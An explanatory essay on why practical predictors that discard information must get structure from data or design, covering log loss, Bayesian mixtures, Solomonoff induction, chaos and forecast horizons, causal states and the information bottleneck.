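# Why a predictor that discards information must learn structure from data, and how this links ideal Bayesian prediction to machine learning

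## What does a predictor do, and what would an ideal one do?

A sequence predictor assigns probabilities to the next item in a series, given the items before it. Weather services do this with rainfall, investors with prices, and large language models with text. Since the 1960s mathematicians have been able to describe an ideal predictor, which weighs every hypothesis a computer program can express against everything observed so far, but no machine can run it. The predictors people use keep only part of the past, or describe it with models their makers know to be wrong in places, yet some of them predict very well. Researchers in information theory, statistics and computer science study why these predictors work, what a predictor can safely discard, and how much of modern machine learning the ideal predictor helps explain.

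### Scoring predictions in bits

A predictor is a fixed rule. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines it as a function that takes any finite sequence of outcomes and returns a probability for each possible next outcome. For coin flips, one predictor always gives heads a probability of 1/2, whatever came before. Another gives heads a probability equal to the fraction of flips so far that landed heads.

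The score used here is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. A probability of 1/2 on the actual outcome gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits. A predictor that is certain has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong. The textbook *Deep Learning Interviews* (2022) works through the example of a coin that lands heads 98% of the time. A predictor with the right probabilities loses about 0.03 bits on each head and about 5.6 bits on each tail.

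The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the whole sequence. Log loss also measures the length of an encoding. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses the example of marbles in four colours with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Someone who records the draws in binary can use a one-digit codeword for the most common colour, two digits for the next and three for each of the rare ones, which averages 1.75 digits per draw instead of 2. Those codeword lengths are exactly the log losses, and in general, apart from rounding, a predictor with low log loss on some data can be used to write that data down briefly.

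Entropy is the average log loss of a predictor that uses the true probabilities, and no predictor can have a lower average loss. It is 1 bit per flip for a fair coin, 0 for a coin that always lands heads, and 0.1414 bits for the 98% coin. A predictor that gives heads probability 1/2 on every flip of the 98% coin has a loss of 1 bit per flip, about 0.86 bits above the entropy.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of the second minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. For example, a different coin might start out fair and then repeat its previous face 98% of the time. Half of its flips are heads in the long run, so a predictor that ignores the past has an average loss of at least 1 bit per flip. A predictor that uses the previous flip can reduce this to 0.1414 bits. The difference, about 0.86 bits, is the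 mutual information between one flip and the next. Counting heads would not reveal this regularity, because it lies entirely in how each flip depends on the previous one. Pinkard and Waller give an example with weaker dependence, an urn of four colours where each draw repeats the previous colour with probability 5/8. The first draw has an entropy of 2 bits, and each later draw has about 1.55 bits once the previous draw is known.

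### Predicting with many hypotheses at once

All of this assumed that we know the true probabilities, but in practice nobody does. A Bayesian predictor instead starts with a collection of hypotheses, each itself a predictor, and gives each one a weight that expresses how credible it is before any data come in. These starting weights are the prior. The Bayesian predictor's probability for the next outcome is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. After each outcome, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

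Suppose there are two hypotheses, "the coin is fair" and "the coin always lands heads", each with weight 1/2. The first three flips land heads. The fair-coin hypothesis gave that run a probability of 1/8 and the other gave it 1, so the weights become 1/9 and 8/9, and the mixture gives a fourth head probability 17/18. If the fourth flip lands tails instead, the mixture loses about 4.2 bits on that flip. The weight of "always heads" drops to zero, so the mixture then predicts exactly as the fair-coin hypothesis does. Over the four flips, the mixture loses 5 bits in total and the fair-coin hypothesis loses 4.

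That the gap is exactly 1 bit is no accident. Let x be any sequence of observations, p(x) the probability that one particular hypothesis gives to it, and w that hypothesis's prior weight. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w · p(x), so

mixture(x) ≥ w · p(x)

and, taking minus the logarithm of both sides,

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the hypothesis + log₂(1/w).

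In the example w was 1/2, so the bound was log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of 1/1024 can be at most 10 bits ahead of the mixture. This limit applies to the whole sequence, so the average lead is at most a hundredth of a bit per flip over a thousand flips, and negligible over a million. The proof assumes nothing about how the data arose. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence.

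The bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture contains a good hypothesis. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the mixture never beats its best member over the whole run. *The New AI* gives the practical example of adding up the weighted probabilities that 1,000 commercial stock-market prediction packages assign to future financial data. This mixture would be useless if all the packages were, but with equal weights it could trail the best of them by at most about 10 bits in total, and by less if several predict almost equally well.

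### Putting every program into the mixture

The obvious response is to include every program as a hypothesis. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print the sequence. In its modern form, Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with a mixture over all programs, in which a program of n bits gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program can be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1.

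Solomonoff induction has an equivalent description in terms of coin flips. Suppose a fair coin decides each bit of the program fed to the machine. The probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with that sequence. A particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 1/1024, and sequences that many short programs produce are more likely than sequences that only long programs produce.

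The mixture bound now applies to every program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states that the extra log loss against any other machine stays below the length in bits of the program that emulates it. If a 1,000-bit program prints an endless sequence exactly, that program has no loss, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits on the entire sequence. It loses at least 1 bit whenever the outcome it considered more probable fails to occur, so someone who always bet on that outcome would make at most 1,000 wrong bets. The predictor is ideal in this sense, but Young also notes that program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs, and a sufficiently bad choice of machine makes the bounds arbitrarily large. Whether anything could justify one prior over another is a separate and harder question.

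The ideal is also impossible to compute. Exact probabilities would require finding every program whose output begins with the data so far, but some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and others run forever without printing. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will ever stop, and the same obstacle arises here. One can run more programs for longer and add up the weights of those that fit the data. The sum rises towards the true value, but there is no way to know how much is still missing. The probability of the next outcome is a ratio of two such sums, and Sterkenburg notes that more computation can make the estimate of this ratio worse for a while.

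No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, even by a cleverer method that skips the enumeration. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short form of it. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that consults it before each flip and prints whichever face it gave the lower probability, or heads if there is a tie. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every flip of the resulting sequence, so its total loss grows without limit. Solomonoff induction's total loss on the same sequence is finite, because a finite program generates the sequence, so Solomonoff induction must be a different predictor. Researchers have built restricted versions that do run, but each gives up the guarantee over all programs.

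### Fifty years of stock prices

Solomonoff induction, as Manfred (2015) describes it in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, searches for the programs that output the data so far exactly, then predicts with a weighted average of them. The post starts with the most direct way to reduce the computation so that it can run on a real computer, which is to search many simple programs instead of all programs and stop each one after a fixed time. This limited version approaches the ideal as computing power grows.

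Manfred then imagines running the limited version on the largest supercomputer of the day, with the last 50 years of stock-market prices as data. It finds nothing of use, because useful programs that reproduce the prices perfectly are so rare that the search runs out of time before reaching one. Fifty years contain about 12,500 trading days. If each day's price held just one bit that no rule generates, a program that printed the prices exactly would have to contain all those bits, and the number of 12,500-bit strings to search through has more than 3,700 digits.

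Manfred considers whether a computer too limited to run Solomonoff induction could instead average over its uncertainty about what the induction would output. This falls under logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that are too laborious to work out. But the methods available at the time relied on proving that certain outputs are impossible, and searching through proofs about huge numbers of programs is no more feasible than running the programs.

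People who forecast prices use quite different methods, which do work. They fit curves to the data, smooth it, filter out as noise whatever they can't explain, and use models that match reality only roughly. All of these methods discard information, which makes the computation manageable. Manfred complains that they are hard to fit into a framework as general as Solomonoff induction, so the theory with the guarantees has little to do with what forecasters do.

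The problem in this thought experiment comes from combining blind search with the demand for exact reproduction. The mixture bound is not at fault, since it holds for a thousand forecasting packages as well as for all programs. A hypothesis that gives tomorrow's price a sensible spread of probabilities doesn't have to reproduce anything, and a computer can run many such hypotheses. But someone still has to choose which ones to include and which features of fifty years of prices they should use.

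### Two ways to discard

A summary is what a predictor keeps of the past. Formally, it is a function that maps the full record of observations to something usually smaller, such as the latest coin flip, the number of heads so far, or a thirty-day moving average of a price. Two different pasts can have the same summary, and a predictor that uses only the summary must then make the same prediction for both.

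Dropping data in this way differs from using a simplified model, and Manfred's post treats the two separately. One proposal is to allow a model to be wrong about some fraction of the observations and still favour it for being simple. The other is to predict a processed version of the observations, such as a smoothed one, instead of the raw data.

The coin that repeats itself 98% of the time shows the difference. Suppose a predictor keeps only the number of flips so far and drops their faces. Its average loss is at least 1 bit per flip, however much it computes, because the number of flips carries no information about the next face. Suppose a second predictor instead keeps every flip but uses a crude model in which the coin repeats itself 80% of the time. Its average loss is about 0.36 bits per flip, compared with 0.14 for the right model. A better model could remove the extra 0.22 bits, because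 the recorded flips contain all the information needed to correct the 80% figure.

In practice the two often occur together. Someone who smooths a price series and fits a straight line to the result has discarded the daily movements and adopted a model that nobody believes is exactly true. If the forecasts are poor, a better curve may improve the model, but recovering the daily movements requires the original prices.

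## Why does the amount of discarded information not settle how good the predictions are?

The number of bits a crude model discards does not settle how good its predictions are, though Manfred's first idea was to calculate the lost accuracy from that number. Suppose a forecaster groups temperatures recorded to a tenth of a degree into bins 1.6 degrees wide, so that each bin covers 16 possible readings. If the 16 are equally likely, the grouping discards 4 bits per reading. Under Manfred's proposal, those 4 bits would also determine how uncertain the forecaster should be about the ideal prediction, given the crude one. The ideal value would be one of about 16 candidates, and if these were close together, the forecaster could attach a sensible margin of error without knowing anything about weather.

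Manfred rejects the idea because nothing guarantees that the candidates lie close together. A small difference in initial conditions can send a hurricane along a very different route, so a weather model with missing information can miss the true track by much more than a small random amount. Manfred concludes that the number of discarded bits is not enough to judge the predictions by, and that to do better, a predictor "has to learn a lot from its training data".

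In *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed forecasts for 1,179 Northern Hemisphere storms between 2011 and 2025. Forecasters simulate each storm many times from slightly different starting positions, and the simulated tracks usually fan out smoothly. For 61 storms, about one in twenty, the tracks split strongly into separate branches. Near one of these storms, Typhoon Khanun in 2023, Zou and colleagues found a boundary in the winds. They started pairs of simulated storms 50 km apart, with one storm on each side of the boundary. Five days later, the two storms in each pair were about 1,000 km apart, in different countries. In a simplified model of the same winds, every pair that straddled the boundary separated and no other pair did. A 50 km error in a storm's starting position can therefore have little effect on the forecast or shift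 it by about 1,000 km, depending on where the storm is.

It takes one bit to record which side of the boundary Khanun was on. A forecaster who discards that bit has at most one extra bit of uncertainty about where the storm will go, but it may be the difference between the storm heading for China and heading for Japan. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so one bit of uncertainty can accompany an error of any size in kilometres. Log loss ignores distance too, but the number of discarded bits still doesn't determine how much the log loss increases.

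### The exact cost

Let X be the past, Y the part of the future that someone wants to predict, and T = f(X) the summary. Write H(Y|X) for the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once X is known. This is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor can reach with the whole past, and H(Y|T) is the lowest it can reach with only the summary. The cost of discarding is the difference between them:

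cost = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information between past and future is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), and likewise I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T). Subtracting one from the other cancels H(Y), which leaves

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X).

Someone who has the whole past can compute the summary from it, so being told the summary as well adds nothing, and H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,T). Therefore

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T) = I(X;Y|T).

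The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the amount of predictive information lost by discarding. It measures how much the full past would still reduce uncertainty about the future for someone who already has the summary.

Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, study this quantity and its limits. It can't be negative, because a predictor with the whole past is free to ignore everything except the summary. For an upper limit, we can swap the roles of past and future, since mutual information is symmetric:

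I(X;Y|T) = H(X|T) − H(X|T,Y) ≤ H(X|T).

H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the past that remains for someone who has only the summary, which is the average number of bits discarded. The predictive information lost therefore cannot exceed H(X|T). The difference between the two is H(X|T,Y), the part of the discarded information that would stay unknown even after the future had been observed.

A low ceiling is a useful guarantee. Y can be the entire future, so a summary that discards one bit loses at most one bit of predictive information in total, however long the predictions continue. But a predictor that discards data to save computation usually discards most of it, and the ceiling is then too high to be of much use. If someone discards a million bits before predicting a single coin flip, the ceiling is a million bits, but they can't lose more than 1 bit because the flip has only 1 bit of entropy.

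A predictor can discard infinitely many bits without its predictions getting any worse. Geiger and Kubin analyse principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with the few combinations of them along which the data vary most. If the measurements are real numbers with endless digits, dropping any of the combinations discards infinitely many bits. But no predictive information is lost if the remaining combinations contain everything relevant to the quantity of interest.

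The use of log loss here can be justified by a requirement on how extra information is valued. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, considered every way of scoring predictions and measured the value of extra information by how much it lowers the best achievable expected loss. They required, roughly, that merging outcomes the extra information can't help to tell apart must not make that information look more valuable. With three or more possible outcomes, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. If the predictor already has some information, such as a summary, the measure becomes conditional mutual information. With only two outcomes, other measures also qualify, so the case for log loss is weaker.

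### Equal losses, unequal costs

Suppose the past consists of two independent fair coin flips, A and B, and the future is a copy of A. A predictor that keeps only A discards one bit but loses no predictive information. A predictor that keeps only B also discards one bit, but it has to guess the future, so it loses a full bit of predictive information. These are the smallest and largest losses possible when one bit is discarded. The loss can also fall in between. If the future matches A only 98% of the time, discarding A loses 0.86 bits, the same as ignoring the previous flip of the coin that usually repeats itself.

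In that example, anyone with a record of past cases could find the useful flip by comparing each flip with what followed. This method can fail completely. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Let the future be the XOR of A and B. Someone who knows both flips predicts it perfectly. Someone who knows only that A is 0 can work out that the future will equal B, but B is a fair coin flip, so the prediction is still fifty-fifty. If A is 1, the future is the opposite of B, which is no easier to guess. In symbols,

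I(A;Y) = 0, I(B;Y) = 0, but I(A,B;Y) = 1.

A forecaster who tested the flips one at a time would find both useless, although dropping either one makes the predictions worse by 1 bit, the maximum possible. Keeping only the XOR of the two flips discards one of the two original bits, just as keeping only A does, but it doesn't make the predictions any worse.

Testing larger groups of observations doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the future is 1 if 20 coin flips contain an odd number of heads, and 0 otherwise. Knowing any 19 of the flips doesn't help predict it, because the result still depends on the missing flip. All 20 flips determine the future, and so does a single bit that records whether the number of heads is odd. To find that bit, a predictor needs some reason to consider oddness.

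### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

Forecasters often keep all their observations but round them, and whether the lost digits matter depends on what happens to them next. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, use a simple rule to show how they can come to matter. Start with a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part if there is one:

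x → 2x mod 1.

Doubling 0.8 and dropping the whole part gives 0.6, and doing the same to 0.6 gives 0.2. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that crossed the point. Suppose a predictor knows that the starting number begins 0.1101 in binary. After one step it knows the digits 0.101, then 0.01, then 0.1, and after the fourth step it knows none. In general, k known digits run out after k steps. Equivalently, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues state in *Predictability*, knowing k digits after t steps requires knowing t + k digits at the start.

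The rule x → x/2 moves every digit one place to the right. The predictor that started with 0.1101 has 0.01101 after one step and 0.001101 after two. Its uncertainty about the number shrinks from 1/16 to 1/32 and then to 1/64.

The identity gives the added prediction loss in each case. Let the starting number have 100 binary digits, each as random as a coin flip, and let the predictor keep the first four and discard the other 96. An instrument displays the first ten digits of the current number, and the predictor must forecast the display. At the start, the loss is 6 bits under both rules, one for each displayed digit that the predictor discarded. Under the doubling rule, it rises by 1 bit per step and reaches 10 bits after four steps, when the display no longer shows any digit the predictor kept. Under the halving rule, it falls by 1 bit per step and reaches zero after six steps. By then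 the discarded digits have all moved past the end of the display, though a more sensitive instrument would show them again.

Under the doubling rule, the total prediction loss can also reach its upper limit. Someone who watches only the first digit of the display for 99 steps eventually sees all 96 discarded digits. The predictor can't predict any of them better than chance, so it loses one bit on each, for a total of 96 bits.

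A number called the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast small errors grow or shrink. If two starting points are a tiny distance δ₀ apart, then after t steps the distance between them is roughly

δₜ ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt).

The exponent λ is the average growth rate of errors per step over a long run, for errors that start small enough to stay small throughout. Under the doubling rule, the error doubles at each step, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Under the halving rule, λ = −ln 2. Dividing λ by ln 2 gives the rate in binary digits, so the doubling rule loses one known digit per step and the halving rule gains one.

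When λ is positive and the system stays within a bounded region, the system is chaotic. A forecast that can tolerate an error of Δ then lasts for about

(1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

steps. The logarithm makes better measurement a slow way to extend a forecast. Under the doubling rule, a thousandfold improvement in the initial measurement gains about ten steps.

A system with several variables has several exponents, because errors can grow in some directions and shrink in others. Suppose a predictor tracks two numbers, one that doubles at each step and one that halves, and can store 20 binary digits. If it stores ten digits of each, its forecast of the doubling number lasts ten steps. If it uses all 20 for the doubling number, that forecast lasts 20 steps. It then has no information about the halving number's starting value, but after ten steps that number is below a thousandth anyway. Both options keep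 20 digits, but the second forecasts the doubling number twice as far ahead. Choosing it requires knowing which number doubles.

Forecasts of real storms are also more sensitive to some changes in the starting weather than to others. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 storms in the western North Pacific. For each storm, they searched for the change, within a size limit, that would most disturb the forecast five days later. The changes they found had particular spatial patterns and grew faster than random ones. Weather systems far from the storm also mattered more for forecasts this long. A forecaster who kept fine detail around the storm and rounded everything else might therefore discard the information that matters most to the forecast.

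A system's largest exponent doesn't determine what one can forecast, either. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of two planets and a very light asteroid whose path is chaotic. The three-body system has a positive exponent, so the formula above would give the planets the same short forecast range as the asteroid. But the asteroid barely pulls on the planets, whose motion stays predictable for a very long time. The formula fails here because it assumes tiny errors, while the error in the asteroid's predicted path soon becomes as large as the region the asteroid moves in.

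How much a summary worsens predictions also depends on what someone wants to predict. *The information bottleneck method* starts from this idea and compresses data as far as possible while preserving a fixed amount of information about a second variable that the user chooses. In a comment on Manfred's post, jacob_cannell made the related practical point that a system built to predict all its observations tends to waste computation on features of little use for its task.

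### Built in or learned?

The conditional mutual information depends on the joint probabilities of past and future. Two worlds can have identical pasts and differ only in what follows, as when the future copies A in one and B in the other. No rule based only on the past and the amount of information to discard can choose the right summary in both. For a predictor to do well reliably, its choice of summary, its model, or both must therefore reflect how past and future are related.

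The identity doesn't prove Manfred's stronger conclusion that the predictor has to learn these facts from its training data. A programmer who knows the doubling rule can write it into a program that needs no training data. From a single observation of the current number, the program can forecast one step ahead for each digit it has.

Modern weather forecasting, for example, grew out of fluid mechanics, as Chibbaro and Vulpiani point out. Physicists derived the equations of fluid motion from Newton's laws, some thermodynamics and the assumption that matter is continuous, without having to extract them from weather records. Pu and colleagues used one such physics-based model, WRF, alongside a learned model. WRF divides the atmosphere into columns about 15 km across and uses separate formulas for processes such as cloud formation and radiation. Its designers supplied both the summary and the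 rule for predicting from it.

The designers' knowledge ultimately came from observation. This means that somebody had to learn how the past relates to the future, but not that the predictor had to. The distinction matters in practice because a predictor with built-in physics can forecast a situation for which it has no past records.

The post's conclusion follows if we add the premise that nobody can give the predictor the relevant facts in a form it can use. This premise is reasonable for Manfred's purposes. Manfred wants a method nearly as general as Solomonoff induction, for an agent that builds its own models of the world, and no designer could write down in advance how every part of the world works. The premise also holds in many narrower fields. Chibbaro and Vulpiani name ecology and biology, where scientists often can't derive the equations from established theory and have to combine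 intuition with data.

Even a forecaster who knows the laws completely may not know which variables to use. The equations for a turbulent fluid fit on one line, but describing a strongly turbulent flow at one moment takes more than ten trillion numbers, according to a rough formula given by Chibbaro and Vulpiani. Nobody can measure that many, so a forecaster has to work with a coarser description, and the equations don't specify which one. Chibbaro and Vulpiani regard finding the right variables as the main effort in building a theory of any complicated phenomenon. Data can help with that even when the laws are known.

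A predictor that needs to learn from data may still be unable to, and they were pessimistic about its chances. They considered a method that searches the records for a past state similar to the present one and predicts whatever followed it. The length of record this method needs grows exponentially with the system's effective number of dimensions. To find a match within about one part in a hundred, it needs about 10¹² observations for six dimensions and about 10¹⁶ for eight. They concluded that even in the era of big data, there was not enough data to model complex phenomena without theory.

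That conclusion was too strong, because the estimate of 10¹² observations applies to a method that relies on the same state recurring. A learner that generalises in other ways can need far fewer. FuXi, the neural network in Pu and colleagues' study, was trained on 39 years of weather, which contain only about 57,000 six-hour intervals, yet its average position error on the 12 storms after five days was 272 km, against 364 km for WRF.

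FuXi's training data, however, came from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physics-based model, so the data already contained some of the physics. People also chose the quantities FuXi would predict, five at each of 13 levels of the atmosphere and five at the surface. They chose a grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree, which removed any finer detail before training began.

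## Which parts of the past can a predictor forget without loss?

A predictor can forget anything that makes no difference to its probabilities for the future. For the coin that repeats its previous face 98% of the time, that means every flip but the latest. For a coin whose bias is fixed but unknown, the order of the flips makes no difference, because the numbers of heads and tails determine every prediction. Statisticians call a summary T a sufficient statistic for the future Y when discarding the rest of the past X costs nothing:

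I(X;Y|T) = 0, or equivalently I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

A sufficient statistic can be large. The whole past is a sufficient statistic, and so are the last ten flips of the 98% coin. A predictor with limited memory needs the smallest one.

### Grouping pasts by what follows them

In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young described a general way to group pasts for prediction, in the work that founded computational mechanics, the study of how processes store and transform information. Their method puts two pasts in the same group, called a causal state, if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no smaller summary predicts as well. They use "causal" in a very weak sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly leads to another.

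The causal state is sufficient because, by definition, all the pasts in a state imply the same probabilities. Someone who knows the state therefore predicts as well as someone who knows the past.

Any summary smaller than the causal states must merge pasts from different states, which makes its predictions worse. Suppose two such pasts are equally likely, and a 1 always follows the first but follows the second only half the time. A predictor that can't distinguish them has to give 1 a probability of 3/4, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. One that can distinguish them has an average loss of 0.5 bits, so merging adds 0.31 bits. Merging pasts from different states always increases the loss, because the entropy of a mixture of different distributions exceeds the average of their entropies.

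A summary T that loses no predictive information can therefore merge pasts only if they belong to the same causal state. The causal state S is then a function of T, and a function of T can't have more entropy than T, so H(S) ≤ H(T). If the two entropies are equal, T only relabels the causal states, apart from pasts that have probability zero.

Causal states also let a predictor discard past symbols permanently, because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. This would fail if states were defined only by their predictions for the next symbol. In the repeating sequence 0011, a 1 follows both the second 0 and the first 1. A predictor that merged these two positions would predict that 1 correctly, but couldn't determine whether the symbol after it would be 0 or 1.

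### The same memory, put to different use

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) analyses two simple processes that show how much the smallest summary of the past can differ from the obvious one. In the even process, each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that an unpaired 1 is always followed by another 1, so every run of 1s between two 0s has even length.

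The process has two lasting causal states. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is a fair coin flip, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. The process moves from the even state to the odd state half the time and always leaves the odd state after one step. It therefore spends 2/3 of its time in the even state and 1/3 in the odd one, and the entropy of the state is

H(S) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

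A predictor that starts reading in the middle of the sequence can't be sure of the parity until it sees a 0. Until then it passes through two extra causal states. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls these states transient because the process never returns to them.

Many forecasters would instead keep a fixed window of recent symbols. This works whenever the window contains a 0, since the predictor can count the 1s after it. But if the window is all 1s, the predictor can't tell the parity, because the last 0 came before the window. With a window of ten symbols, this happens 1/32 of the time. The predictor's best forecast is then a 2/3 probability of another 1. Its average loss in these cases is 0.918 bits, while a predictor that knew the parity would average 0.667. Averaged over all windows, the difference is about 0.008 bits per symbol.

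Adding two symbols to the window halves this loss, but no finite window removes it. Crutchfield and Feldman found almost exactly this rate of decline when they fitted a curve to the process's entropies. The ten-symbol window takes about 7.6 bits to store, eight times as much as the parity, and still predicts slightly worse. The loss recurs at every step because the window slides, and it adds up to about 8 bits per thousand symbols.

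The golden mean process forbids two 1s in a row. After a 0, a fair coin flip decides the next symbol, and after a 1, the next symbol is always 0. (Crutchfield and Feldman forbid two 0s instead, which only swaps the labels.) A predictor needs to remember only the last symbol. That symbol is 0 two-thirds of the time, so the state again takes 0.918 bits to store.

The two processes nevertheless differ in how much the past reveals about the future. In the even process, someone who saw only the future could work out the state by counting the 1s before the first 0. Past and future therefore share the full 0.918 bits. In the golden mean process, a future that begins with 1 shows that the last symbol was 0. But two-thirds of futures begin with 0, in which case the last symbol is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. On average, that leaves 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the state, so past and future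 share only about 0.252 bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the exact value, log₂ 3 − 4/3.

A predictor of the golden mean process therefore has to store more than three times as much information as it can use. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that H(S) can never be smaller than the mutual information between past and future, and they warn against treating that mutual information as the memory a process needs. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) instead describes it as the cost of amnesia. A predictor that forgot the past once and then remembered every later symbol would lose a total of 0.918 bits on the even process and 0.252 on the golden mean process.

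The smallest sufficient summary can also be unbounded. Crutchfield and Feldman describe a source with three hidden states in which a 1 reveals the current state, but every 0 after it leaves the observer unsure which of two states the source is in. After one 0, the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/4. After two 0s the probability is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and it keeps rising towards 1/2. Each number of 0s since the last 1 gives different probabilities, so each is a separate causal state. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and researchers have since found that trained neural networks encode such probabilities. A predictor with a fixed amount of memory can't track them exactly for this source, so it has to accept some loss.

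### Paying for memory

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) motivates lossy summaries by the fact that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. For the sequences considered here that is too strong, since the causal states always provide one, but they don't help a predictor that can't store them. *The information bottleneck method*, in which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way to choose something smaller, looks for the summary that minimises

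I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the past, and the second rewards the bits it keeps about the future. Since I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y) minus the cost of discarding, and I(X;Y) is the same for every summary, the objective amounts to minimising

I(X;T) + β · cost.

β is the most bits of memory worth using to avoid losing one bit of information about the future. If β is 5, another bit of memory is worth keeping when it reduces that loss by more than a fifth of a bit. If β is 1 or less, it is best to keep nothing, because no summary holds more information about the future than about the past. As β grows without limit, the summary retains everything that helps prediction.

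The method allows a summary to be partly random, so it can keep fractions of a bit. For example, a predictor of the golden mean process could toss a coin whenever the last symbol is 1, and record the 1 only if the coin lands heads. This would cut the information it keeps about the past from 0.918 bits to 0.317 (about a third), while preserving 0.109 of the 0.252 bits about the future (43%).

Solving the problem for many values of β gives the trade-off curve of I(T;Y) against I(X;T). The curve starts at zero, rises less and less steeply, and levels off at I(X;Y) when the memory, I(X;T), equals the entropy of the causal states. No summary lies above the curve, which *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as a monotonic, concave line between the feasible and the infeasible. Where the curve is smooth, its slope is 1/β, the predictive information gained per extra bit of memory.

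Each point on the curve satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · 2^(−β · D(x,t)),

where p(t|x) is the probability of assigning the past x to the summary value t. D(x,t) is the extra expected log loss from using t's probabilities for the future when x's are correct. Pasts therefore tend to go to summary values that predict well for them, and a larger β makes the assignment stricter. An algorithm starts from a guess, works out what each summary value predicts, reassigns the pasts, and repeats. The user doesn't have to define which pasts count as similar, because D follows from the objective. Tishby and colleagues chose mutual information on intuitive grounds. Researchers later connected the method to compression scored by log loss, as *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) points out.

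In a time series, the natural choice for Y is the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, explained how the bottleneck relates to causal states. Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, proved that the best summary of the past becomes the causal states as β grows without limit. The method must still penalize memory, however slightly, because otherwise the whole past would score as well as the causal states, which are a smaller summary.

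Still and colleagues also traced the curve for several processes, using pasts of three symbols and futures of two. For the repeating sequence 0011, the curve is a straight line. Two bits of memory are enough to identify the position in the cycle and predict the future perfectly, and one bit captures exactly half of the predictive information. The best one-bit summary gives two of the four possible continuations a probability of 1/2 each. The sequence itself contains no randomness, so this uncertainty comes entirely from discarding the other bit.

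Other processes allow a better trade-off between memory and prediction. Still and colleagues considered a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. Lossless prediction requires all 2.98 bits of the three-symbol past, but a summary a third of that size captures half of the predictive information, and a summary 70% of that size captures 90%.

### How little of a long record matters

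In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby define predictive information as the mutual information between the last N observations and the entire future, and ask how it grows with N.

They simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, which can be read as sequences of 1s and 0s. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. Only the latest spin helps to predict the next, so the predictive information soon stopped growing. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. A longer record helps to estimate the current strength, so the predictive information grew with the logarithm of N. In the third, spins interacted at all distances, and the strengths of these interactions changed at random in the same way. With many strengths to learn, the predictive information grew faster,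 as a power of N. The total entropy grew in proportion to N in all three chains.

When a predictor has to learn K unknown parameters, the predictive information grows roughly as

(K/2) · log₂ N.

The coin of unknown bias has one parameter, so each doubling of the record adds half a bit of information about future flips. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, a record of 1,000 flips has an entropy of about 726 bits. The number of heads is sufficient for prediction and takes about 10 bits to store. Only about 4.4 of those bits are information about future flips. The rest reflect chance variation in the count.

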